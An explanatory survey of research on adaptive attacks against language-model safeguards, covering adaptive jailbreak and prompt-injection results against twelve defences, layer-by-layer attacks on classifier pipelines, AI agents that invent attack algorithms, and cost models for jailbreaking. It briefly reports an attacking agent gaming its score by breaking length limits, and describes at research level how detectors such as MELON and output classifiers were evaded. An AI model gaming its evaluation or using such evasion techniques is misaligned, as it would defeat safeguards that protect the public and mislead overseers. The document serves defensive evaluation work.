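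### Why researchers had to learn this twice

Most of these ideas come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes pixels slightly to make a program mislabel a picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and that were supposed to withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on making the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that gradients could not pass through.

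The misleading pictures still existed, but the standard attack programs could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues adapted the programs. Where a processing step blocked the gradient, they substituted an approximation, and where a defence used randomness, they averaged over it. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They also listed signs that a test was too weak, such as a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box attack is not working properly.

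By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they studied, though most had passed such a test. Many of the original papers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools. The hard part was studying each defence to find the component it depended on. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

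Research on language models then largely went back to static tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, most papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection either replayed a fixed set of old prompts or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power, without adapting it to the defence. They consider this worse than research on image classifiers was a decade earlier.

One practical reason for the relapse was that language models are harder to test than image classifiers. With image classifiers, a gradient program that needs little compute finds the worst case more reliably than any person, so a researcher can run a strong test overnight. Rando and colleagues point out that language models have no equivalent. The best attacks on them often come from human experts, who are expensive to hire and whose work is hard to standardise.

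*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed how much automated tests could miss. The researchers hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B in ordinary conversations, with up to 30 minutes per attempt and up to three people trying each of 240 harmful goals. On the three defences with public code, the testers' success rate was between 20 and 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, Cygnet, the testers succeeded 70.4% of the time, whereas Cygnet's paper had reported a 0% success rate for every attack tested.

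The automated attacks were limited to a single message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from human skill and how much from the longer conversation, and Li and colleagues advise caution about it. A more informative result is that the two kinds of test ranked the defences differently. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but people broke Cygnet more often than RR.

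Static tests are still useful for rejecting weak defences early. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses only prompts that were already public, on the grounds that a defence that fails against these is unlikely to withstand an attacker who adapts.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The largest test of this kind on language models is the one by Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 defences of four types:

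- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it. RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks it has not seen.
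- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat and then shows it the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken over. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, because the action then probably came from planted text.

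Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, two against jailbreaks (RPO and Circuit Breakers) and ten against prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful goals against RPO, on all of them against Circuit Breakers, and in every case they tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task from the one assigned. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

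For the other eight defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions. AgentDojo includes a static attack, so static and adaptive results can be compared on the same tasks. Seven of the eight defences can be added to any model, and the table gives the attack success rates against them with two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
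|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%.

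The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest argument against static tests. The fixed attack never worked on this model, but the search attack worked three times out of four. A developer who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence.

PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Few companies would accept a filter that stopped their agent from doing almost half the work it could otherwise do, and a version tuned to raise fewer false alarms might well be easier to attack.

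Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the goals, models and criteria for success vary. The rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard therefore do not show that PIGuard is the better defence. Each rate is also a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers ran the search once per scenario. They noticed that results varied widely between runs and expected repeated runs to do better.

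The 12 defences also do not include designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. The team left these out because its attack would have failed in most of the scenarios. But the pattern extends beyond these 12. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a separate study in which white-box adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight agent defences tested.

The attack on MELON gives a rare measurement of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. When the attacking model received a full description, it soon began writing instructions that took effect in the first run but not the second, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy had therefore stopped about one attack in five. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, since most attacks worked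 even when the design was hidden.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest on AgentDojo, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote the planted text by hand. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. An attacker who plants text on a web page would not normally see that much.

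The researchers could compare people with the search program in 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Up to 500 people had tried each scenario, so the 100% success rate describes the group rather than a typical participant. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

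Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% when the same model had no defence. But the average is a poor guide to how skilled attackers would do, because many of the submissions probably came from beginners or from people sending the same text repeatedly. If attackers share what works, the crowd's 100% success rate is the better guide to the risk, but if each has to start from nothing, most of them will fail.

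### Attacking a pipeline one layer at a time

Commercial services usually combine several safeguards, so an attack that beats one may still fail. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a service with an input classifier, a model and an output classifier, all from open-weight models. They made the classifiers strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most real services could tolerate.

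PAP, an existing attack that rewords requests using persuasion techniques, failed on every harmful goal, even with 40 tries at each. The goals came from ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent use. McKenzie and colleagues then developed a separate component to defeat each layer of the defence and joined them into one input. The best of four versions of this staged attack (STACK) succeeded on 71% of the goals. They counted an answer as a success only if their judge rated it as maximally harmful.

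The layers still helped. PAP alone succeeded more often against the model without classifiers than STACK did against the full pipeline, partly because STACK's added components distracted the model from the question. The pipeline also had no exchange classifier, so its output check did not include the request.

STACK worked because the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt. To see why this matters, imagine three layers, and suppose that for each one a random candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An attacker who knows which layer blocked the input can solve them in order, which takes about 1,000 tries for each and 3,000 in total. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker has to get past all three at once, and the average rises to

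1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion tries

A layered defence is easier to break if attackers can tell when they have passed each layer, because they can then work on one layer at a time. A combination lock has the same weakness if each wheel clicks at the right number. This feedback helps attackers less against real defences than against a lock, because real layers are not independent and attackers do not guess at random, but it still helps.

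When McKenzie and colleagues wrote, Claude Opus 4's responses showed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer the same for GPT-5 from indirect signs over several queries. Their main advice is to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. Timing can also reveal which layer blocked a request, because a request that the first check blocks gets a faster reply. To prevent this, a service can run every request through all the layers, though this takes more computing. Vague refusals also make it harder for honest users, such as a biologist with a harmless question, to work out why the service blocked their request.

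Hiding the layer does not stop an attacker who practises elsewhere. In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues developed the parts of the attack aimed at the classifiers on a stand-in pipeline that they fully controlled, then used them on the original target. This succeeded on 33% of the goals, which is a lot for an attack developed mostly on a different system. The figure slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the researchers saved time by testing candidates against the target's individual layers when choosing which to use. The attack also would not have worked on a service that checks answers while the model is still writing them. The result supports keeping a service's classifiers, and any closely related ones, private.

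Attackers can adapt their inputs even when they learn only whether a classifier flagged each query. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute that uses only this information. It found jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, and that also worked on unseen biological misuse questions. The attack made hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered a large number of flags, which would normally lead to bans, but the institute's accounts were exempt. Davies and colleagues conclude that a service cannot rely on judging each exchange separately and should also look for patterns across many requests.

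### AI agents that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" is now only partly true. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invent attack algorithms. The agent, which was Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments, received more than 30 published gradient attacks, their results and a program for scoring new ones on a fixed computing budget. It then repeatedly read earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next one. This is the adaptive loop at a higher level, because the agent searches for attack programs, each of which runs its own search for inputs.

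The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm got 80% of these past the classifier, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. An independent run produced a quite different algorithm that reached 75%. These figures measure how often the classifier let a request through, and an attacker would still have to get a useful answer out of the model behind it.

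In the second experiment, the agent practised on three small models, trying to make them produce random strings of tokens, and never saw the target model. The researchers then tried its best algorithm on the target, the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. Success meant only that the model printed one particular word instead of doing the user's task, which is much easier than making an agent steal data.

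Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods. An agent that started with only one earlier attack did far worse, even with internet access. Like Nasr and colleagues' attacking model, the agent also learned to game its score. Late in one run, it began trying many random starting points and exceeding the permitted length, which improved its results in training but not on new requests. An agent running on Kimi K2.6 did about as well as one running on Claude, so the success did not depend on one company's model.

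Human researchers still made some of the most important decisions in *Claudini*. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the key part of an adaptive attack is choosing what to optimise. The researchers made that choice by studying how the OpenAI classifier formats its verdicts and picking the exact output that the attack should force. The MetaSecAlign result is not really an adaptive attack in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because nobody tailored the algorithm to that defence. It shows that a better general-purpose algorithm can succeed without such tailoring.

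Other systems automate more of the attack design. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits the attack program itself and can add stages or choose different tactics for different targets. *AutoPI* turns a benchmark of fixed prompt injections into an adaptive attack and searches for attacks that differ from one another, so that developers do not train against many versions of the same attack.

*Claudini* proposes making attacks designed by an AI agent the minimum test for any new defence. That seems reasonable for defences with public weights. Running such an agent takes computing power and a library of published methods, but far less expertise than designing an attack by hand, so researchers can no longer say that adaptive testing is too much work.

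It is less clear whether automation also makes the well-resourced attacker the ordinary case. Automation replaces some of the attacker's skill but does not provide access to the target. *Claudini*'s algorithms need gradients from the target, which an attacker can get from an open-weight model but not from a commercial service. The Security Institute's attack does not need gradients, but it took months of research to develop. Davies and colleagues withheld important details from the paper, and after watching experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from it, they found that this would still take substantial work. For now, a novice with an AI agent resembles a well-resourced attacker when the target is a downloadable model or classifier, but much less so when it is a closed service. This could change quickly, because agents that can invent gradient attacks may soon be able to redo the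 institute's research as well.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Some researchers object that tests like these assume an unrealistic attacker, with unlimited computing power and free feedback. This objection predates chatbots. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes "Real attackers don't compute gradients" from work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who compared academic research with industrial practice and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that network intrusion detection systems do not answer queries from outsiders, and that defending against gradient attacks takes a lot of resources for little benefit.

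Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computing than anyone has, whereas many attackers could afford to rent a cluster of processors for a day.

The part of the objection about gradients is weak here. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and used them against only one of the 12 defences. Also, unlike intrusion detectors, chatbots exist to answer strangers' queries.

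Most of the attacks did not need enormous computing power. The search program could make at most 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so even a search that takes a lot of computing may be worthwhile for someone who plans to ask many questions or sell the jailbreak.

A stronger objection is that researchers get feedback that real attackers would not. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real service would hide. Nobody banned their accounts or the Security Institute's. Davies and colleagues say that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account, and that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers who make fewer queries. A defence that fails after thousands of attempts may be adequate if the service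 closes the account after ten.

If a service bans attackers, that is a reason to include bans in the test rather than test with a weaker attacker. In the formal definition, bans are part of the defence D, so the class A should include attackers who open new accounts. Limiting attempts matters a great deal in such a test. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) finds that when attackers split a task across accounts that the service cannot connect, and can retry enough times, even an ideal defender must either block many honest users or let many attacks through.

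Attackers can also get feedback from a system they run themselves, where no one can ban them. In the transfer version of STACK, McKenzie and colleagues did the long search on their own stand-in pipeline, then sent the target at most 40 queries for each harmful goal. This leaves a service little time to notice the attacker before an answer gets through.

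## What an attack costs

Researchers broke nearly every defence described so far, so it is more useful to compare how much effort each one took. In classical security this effort is called the work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to breach a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging language models the same way, by whether a realistic attacker has the resources to carry out an attack rather than by whether one exists.

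An attack success rate after a fixed number of tries doesn't show how much effort the attack took. If one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth try, a test that allows ten tries gives both models a rate of 100%. Tries can also differ in effort, from a single message in one attack to more than a hundred runs of a model in another.

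### Cost per success

A simple formula takes both differences into account:

cost per success = average spend per attempt / success rate

An attack that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so its average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by p. Suppose that a ready-made template costs $0.10 to send and works 2% of the time, while an optimised attack costs $20 and works 80% of the time. The template then costs $5 per success and the optimised attack costs $25. An attacker who can send many messages would therefore do better with the template, despite its much lower success rate. The optimised attack could be the better choice on a service that bans accounts, because it needs only one or two attempts per success, while the template needs about 50.

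The same formula shows how much a defence raises the cost of a successful attack. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to assess where a conversation is heading before it answers. This cut the average success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 74.9% to 14.5%. If each attempt cost the same as before, each success would cost about five times as much.

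The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an attack often works easily on some goals and never on others. If an attack always works on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, its success rate is 20%, but a novice whose one question is among the rest will not get an answer by trying five times.

### Limiting how strange the text can look

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) propose a threat model that limits the attacker in two ways. The input has to look reasonably natural, and they count the computation the attacker uses to produce it.

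To measure how natural a text looks, they count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability that token b follows token a is then

P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

with a small correction so that pairs missing from the collection do not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a passage is the typical value of 1/P across its tokens, or more exactly the geometric mean. If each token has a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before, the perplexity is 100. A string of random symbols contains pairs that almost never occur, so its perplexity is far higher. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and this version uses pairs, so N is 2.

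The filter checks every run of eight tokens in the input and rejects the input if any run exceeds a limit. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They gave the attacker white-box access to the target model, which had a system prompt telling it to be safe.

The two strongest attacks were GCG, which uses gradients, and PRS, which puts the request in a fixed template and uses random search to find a suffix that makes the model comply. The filter stopped almost all of these attacks in their original form. Boreiko and colleagues then restricted both attacks to text that would pass the filter. Averaged over ten open-weight models, PRS succeeded on 89% of requests in its original form without the filter, and on 82% in its adapted form with the filter. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%.

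A stricter limit stops more attacks but blocks more legitimate users. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS succeeded about a quarter of the time at most on Llama 2 7B. The filter's rejection rate also varies widely by language, even at the looser limit. It rejected 0.3% of a set of harmful requests in English, 29% in German and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. Because the filter measures word frequency rather than harm, it would presumably reject many harmless Finnish requests too.

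Like other filters for odd-looking text, this one misses disguises made of ordinary words, such as fictional framing, riddles and agreed code words. It also does not check text inside images. The filter did not change the average success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. But PAIR succeeded only 13% of the time on these models, so the attacks the filter detected best still succeeded most often after attackers adapted them.

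Researchers disagree about whether making an attack more expensive counts as a defence. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model itself to calculate perplexity. The adapted PRS attack succeeded 62% of the time against both, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. They think the second filter gives a false sense of security, because a researcher with a limited budget could run out of money and conclude that no attack exists. Ehghaghi and colleagues think developers should aim to make attacks expensive enough that realistic attackers give up. Both positions seem reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how expensive the attack is. Even the more expensive attack takes roughly an hour or less on one modern data-centre processor, so the extra computation would deter hardly anyone.

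### Risk as a function of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL of them. This lets researchers compare attacks that have little else in common. They used three:

- The template attack places the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random, and runs the target once per try.
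- The iterative attack, PAIR, also runs a second model that reads each refusal and rewrites the request.
- The gradient attack, GCG, computes a gradient and then runs the target on 128 candidate suffixes at every step.

The researchers ran each attack for up to ten steps. After each step, they recorded the share of harmful requests that had succeeded and the average computation used so far. Plotting this share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve. The table shows one useful point on the curve for some of the models: the compute to 50% risk, which is the average computation at which the attack has first succeeded on at least half of the requests. The values are in trillions of operations and are based on 200 requests from the HarmBench collection. A dash means the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps.

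| Model | Gradient | Iterative | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, before instruction and safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | – | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

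Comparing attacks after a fixed number of tries can hide differences in how much computation they use. On the first Tulu model, all three attacks had succeeded on every request by the tenth step, but the gradient attack used 6.4 times as much computation as the template to reach a 50% success rate.

An attacker can choose the attack, so the most important figure for each model is the lowest in its row, which was always the template attack's. The gradient attack cost 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the template attack cost only 2.8 times as much, so the larger model mainly deters attackers who were using an inefficient method. The extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the cost of the template attack by about 16% but made the model more vulnerable to the gradient attack, possibly because the training used attacks written in natural language and GCG's suffixes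 are gibberish.

The average amount of computation needed to attack a model can also hide weak areas. On the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, reaching 50% took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that safety training data covers some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

These figures are better for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is secure. A complete gradient run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request, which almost anyone could afford. The models were small and had no classifiers around them. A dash is also weaker evidence than it appears, because these runs used ten steps and GCG normally runs for hundreds.

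### The price of a universal jailbreak

Commercial services charge for each request and surround their models with more safeguards, so researchers can estimate an attacker's costs in dollars. Timm and colleagues designed the FAR.AI leaderboard study to make such an estimate. Their 67 techniques consist of 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or an appeal to authority, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image, and 6 follow-up messages. They took the ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but wrote their own versions because companies tend to block prompts that circulate widely.

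A valid attack has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. This allows more than 10^8 combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 by choosing techniques that usually work well.

The attacks were tested in three rounds to save money. The first round tested each attack on 8 harmful goals in each domain, and the attack advanced in the domains where it succeeded on at least half. The second round used 24 new goals and the same threshold. The third round used all 72 goals in the domain, and an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

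| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The first two dollar figures are examples of the formula for cost per success. Attacks on Grok succeeded 63 times in 1,000, or 6.3% of the time, so an average of $58 per success implies that the researchers spent about $3.65 per attempt. For Gemini, the success rate was 1.8% and each attempt cost about $5. Expertise helped far more than a lower price per request could have. The expert's attacks succeeded 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, although the study does not put a price on the expert's time or experience.

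Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks from their study because running one against every model and goal would have cost too much. They say such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

### From test results to dollars

An average cost counts ten versions of the same trick as ten discoveries. It also reflects the work of researchers who want to find every jailbreak, whereas an attacker can stop after one. An appendix to the study therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who tests attacks in random order on 8 requests each and drops any that fail on more than half. The attacker tests each remaining attack on 103 requests in total and stops at the first that proves reliable. With 103 requests, an attack whose true success rate is 75% has at most about a 5% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 85% has about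 an 80% chance.

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per request × requests per attack × attacks per success × redundancy

The number of requests per attack is 8 + 95s, where s is the share of attacks that pass the first test. The number of attacks per success is n/W, where n is the number of attacks in the pool and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests. When calculating W, the researchers treat attacks with success rates of 50% or less as useless and those at 90% or more as fully reliable. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful attacks share no techniques, and it rises as they share more.

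Suppose a request costs $0.05 and a tenth of attacks pass the first test. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests on average, or about $0.88. If one attack in 50 passes both tests, finding a reliable one costs about $44. If the successful attacks are similar enough to give a redundancy factor of 3, the estimate rises to about $131.

By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 (chemistry) and $206 (cybersecurity) for Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This changes the order of the domains but not of the models. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but in the appendix it was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok had any universal jailbreaks. The appendix's method gives less weight to jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another or only just reliable, so the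 likely reason is that many of the cybersecurity jailbreaks were one or the other.

The estimates also depend on how sensibly the attacker tests. Someone who skipped the first test and sent 103 requests for every attack would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok, and up to $6,200 for Gemini. According to the announcement, all these figures are for an attacker using FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

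When no attack succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace this with a lower bound. If a share p of all possible attacks works, the chance that n random ones all fail is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the probability that n attacks all fail is about e^(−pn), which falls below 5% once pn exceeds −ln(0.05), or about 3. So after n failures, the researchers can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. They therefore set W to 3. If 1,000 attacks all fail, then at that confidence level an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works. According to the appendix, this would cost $14,200.

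The $14,200 bound is weak evidence of security. A success rate limit of 3 in 1,000 still allows up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks among 10^8 combinations. The bound is the same for every model and domain without a success, so it does not show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure. It depends on the size of the test, and ten times as many failures without a success would have raised it about tenfold. It also applies only to someone drawing at random from this catalogue, and an attacker who adapts might pay much less. Even if the bound held for every method, it would not show that a jailbreak is beyond the novice's budget, because $14,200 is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice.

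None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. This partly reflects real protection, because every service blocked more than 80% of the undisguised biology requests before the model could answer. But the automated judges may also have missed some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found the judges had missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If the judges missed a third of the successes on every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology goals would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses are probably not that even, since ten expert-designed attacks reached the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks is less certain in biology than in the other domains.

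### Hours of expert work

The main resource needed to attack the best-defended models is often skilled people's time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies gives the times as about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one.

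The 40-fold increase in time partly reflects a difference in the task. Davies explains that his team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so they spent the 10 minutes reusing a method, while the 7 hours probably included finding one. The increase is still a real improvement, because the known attacks had evidently stopped working.

Davies gives other examples in which the time a jailbreak took depended on where the company had concentrated its safeguards. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. He attributes most of the progress to investment in safeguards such as classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

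The most recent published figure, from May 2026, is about six hours, which is how long Davies's team needed to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The models may have come from different companies and the harmful requests were probably different, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened since the 7-hour result.

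The hours reported for other tests can look much higher because researchers count them differently. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to find universal jailbreaks for two versions of Anthropic's classifiers. On the older version, four testers found methods that drew sufficiently detailed answers to every target question, taking an average of 27 hours. On the newer version, only one method succeeded, and it took 100 hours to find. These figures exclude the time spent by testers who failed. The UK AI Security Institute instead gives total testing time, reporting that more than 3,700 hours of human testing of Anthropic's classifiers had produced only one fully successful attack.

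Dividing all the hours by that one success gives 3,700 hours, which is the right figure for someone hiring testers without knowing who is good. Someone who already employs the institute's experts would expect to need much less time. The novice probably has neither option, so could need far longer than any of these figures, or effectively unlimited time.

### Worse answers as a cost

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, because the model has to decode a cipher, play a role or follow long instructions while working on the actual question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this capability loss the jailbreak tax. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, they found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%.

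Researchers usually measure the loss with harmless questions that have known answers. They apply the jailbreak to each question and compare the model's accuracy with its normal accuracy:

capability loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to test two disguises that split a request into fragments and obscured the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 32.3% under the first disguise and 49% under the second, relative losses of 56% and 34%. These percentages understate the loss, because the questions have four options and guessing would get about 25% right. The first disguise left the model only slightly above that level.

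In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defence can partly rely on attackers getting bad answers, as these results might suggest. They used newer Claude models and 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. They tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak, because an attacker would choose whatever wording gets the best answers. The table gives the average results on GPQA Diamond.

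| Claude model | Normal accuracy | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Across the study's five question sets, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The stronger models seem to lose less mainly because they can decode disguises that the weaker ones can't. Longer disguises also caused larger losses, whether or not they used a cipher.

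The danger of a jailbroken model depends more on the accuracy it keeps than on the percentage it loses. Opus 4.6 under an average jailbreak answered 87.3% of the GPQA questions correctly, while Cunningham and colleagues reported 74.2% for Claude Opus 4 with no jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks a newer model can therefore still get better help than an honest user got from an older one.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks in these averages do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an attacker could not use them. Among those that do, capability loss still hinders attackers who depend on complex ciphers, but hardly affects those with the resources to run a long automated search. Some complex ciphers got past the classifiers between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the institute's automated attack, got past them at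 least 92% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. It adds a prefix that affects the classifier but leaves the question readable, so the model has nothing to decode. Making the prefix better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. Even with maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's score fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on questions about planning DNA cloning experiments. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%. One possible reason is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step to 85%, it completes the task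 about 20% of the time.

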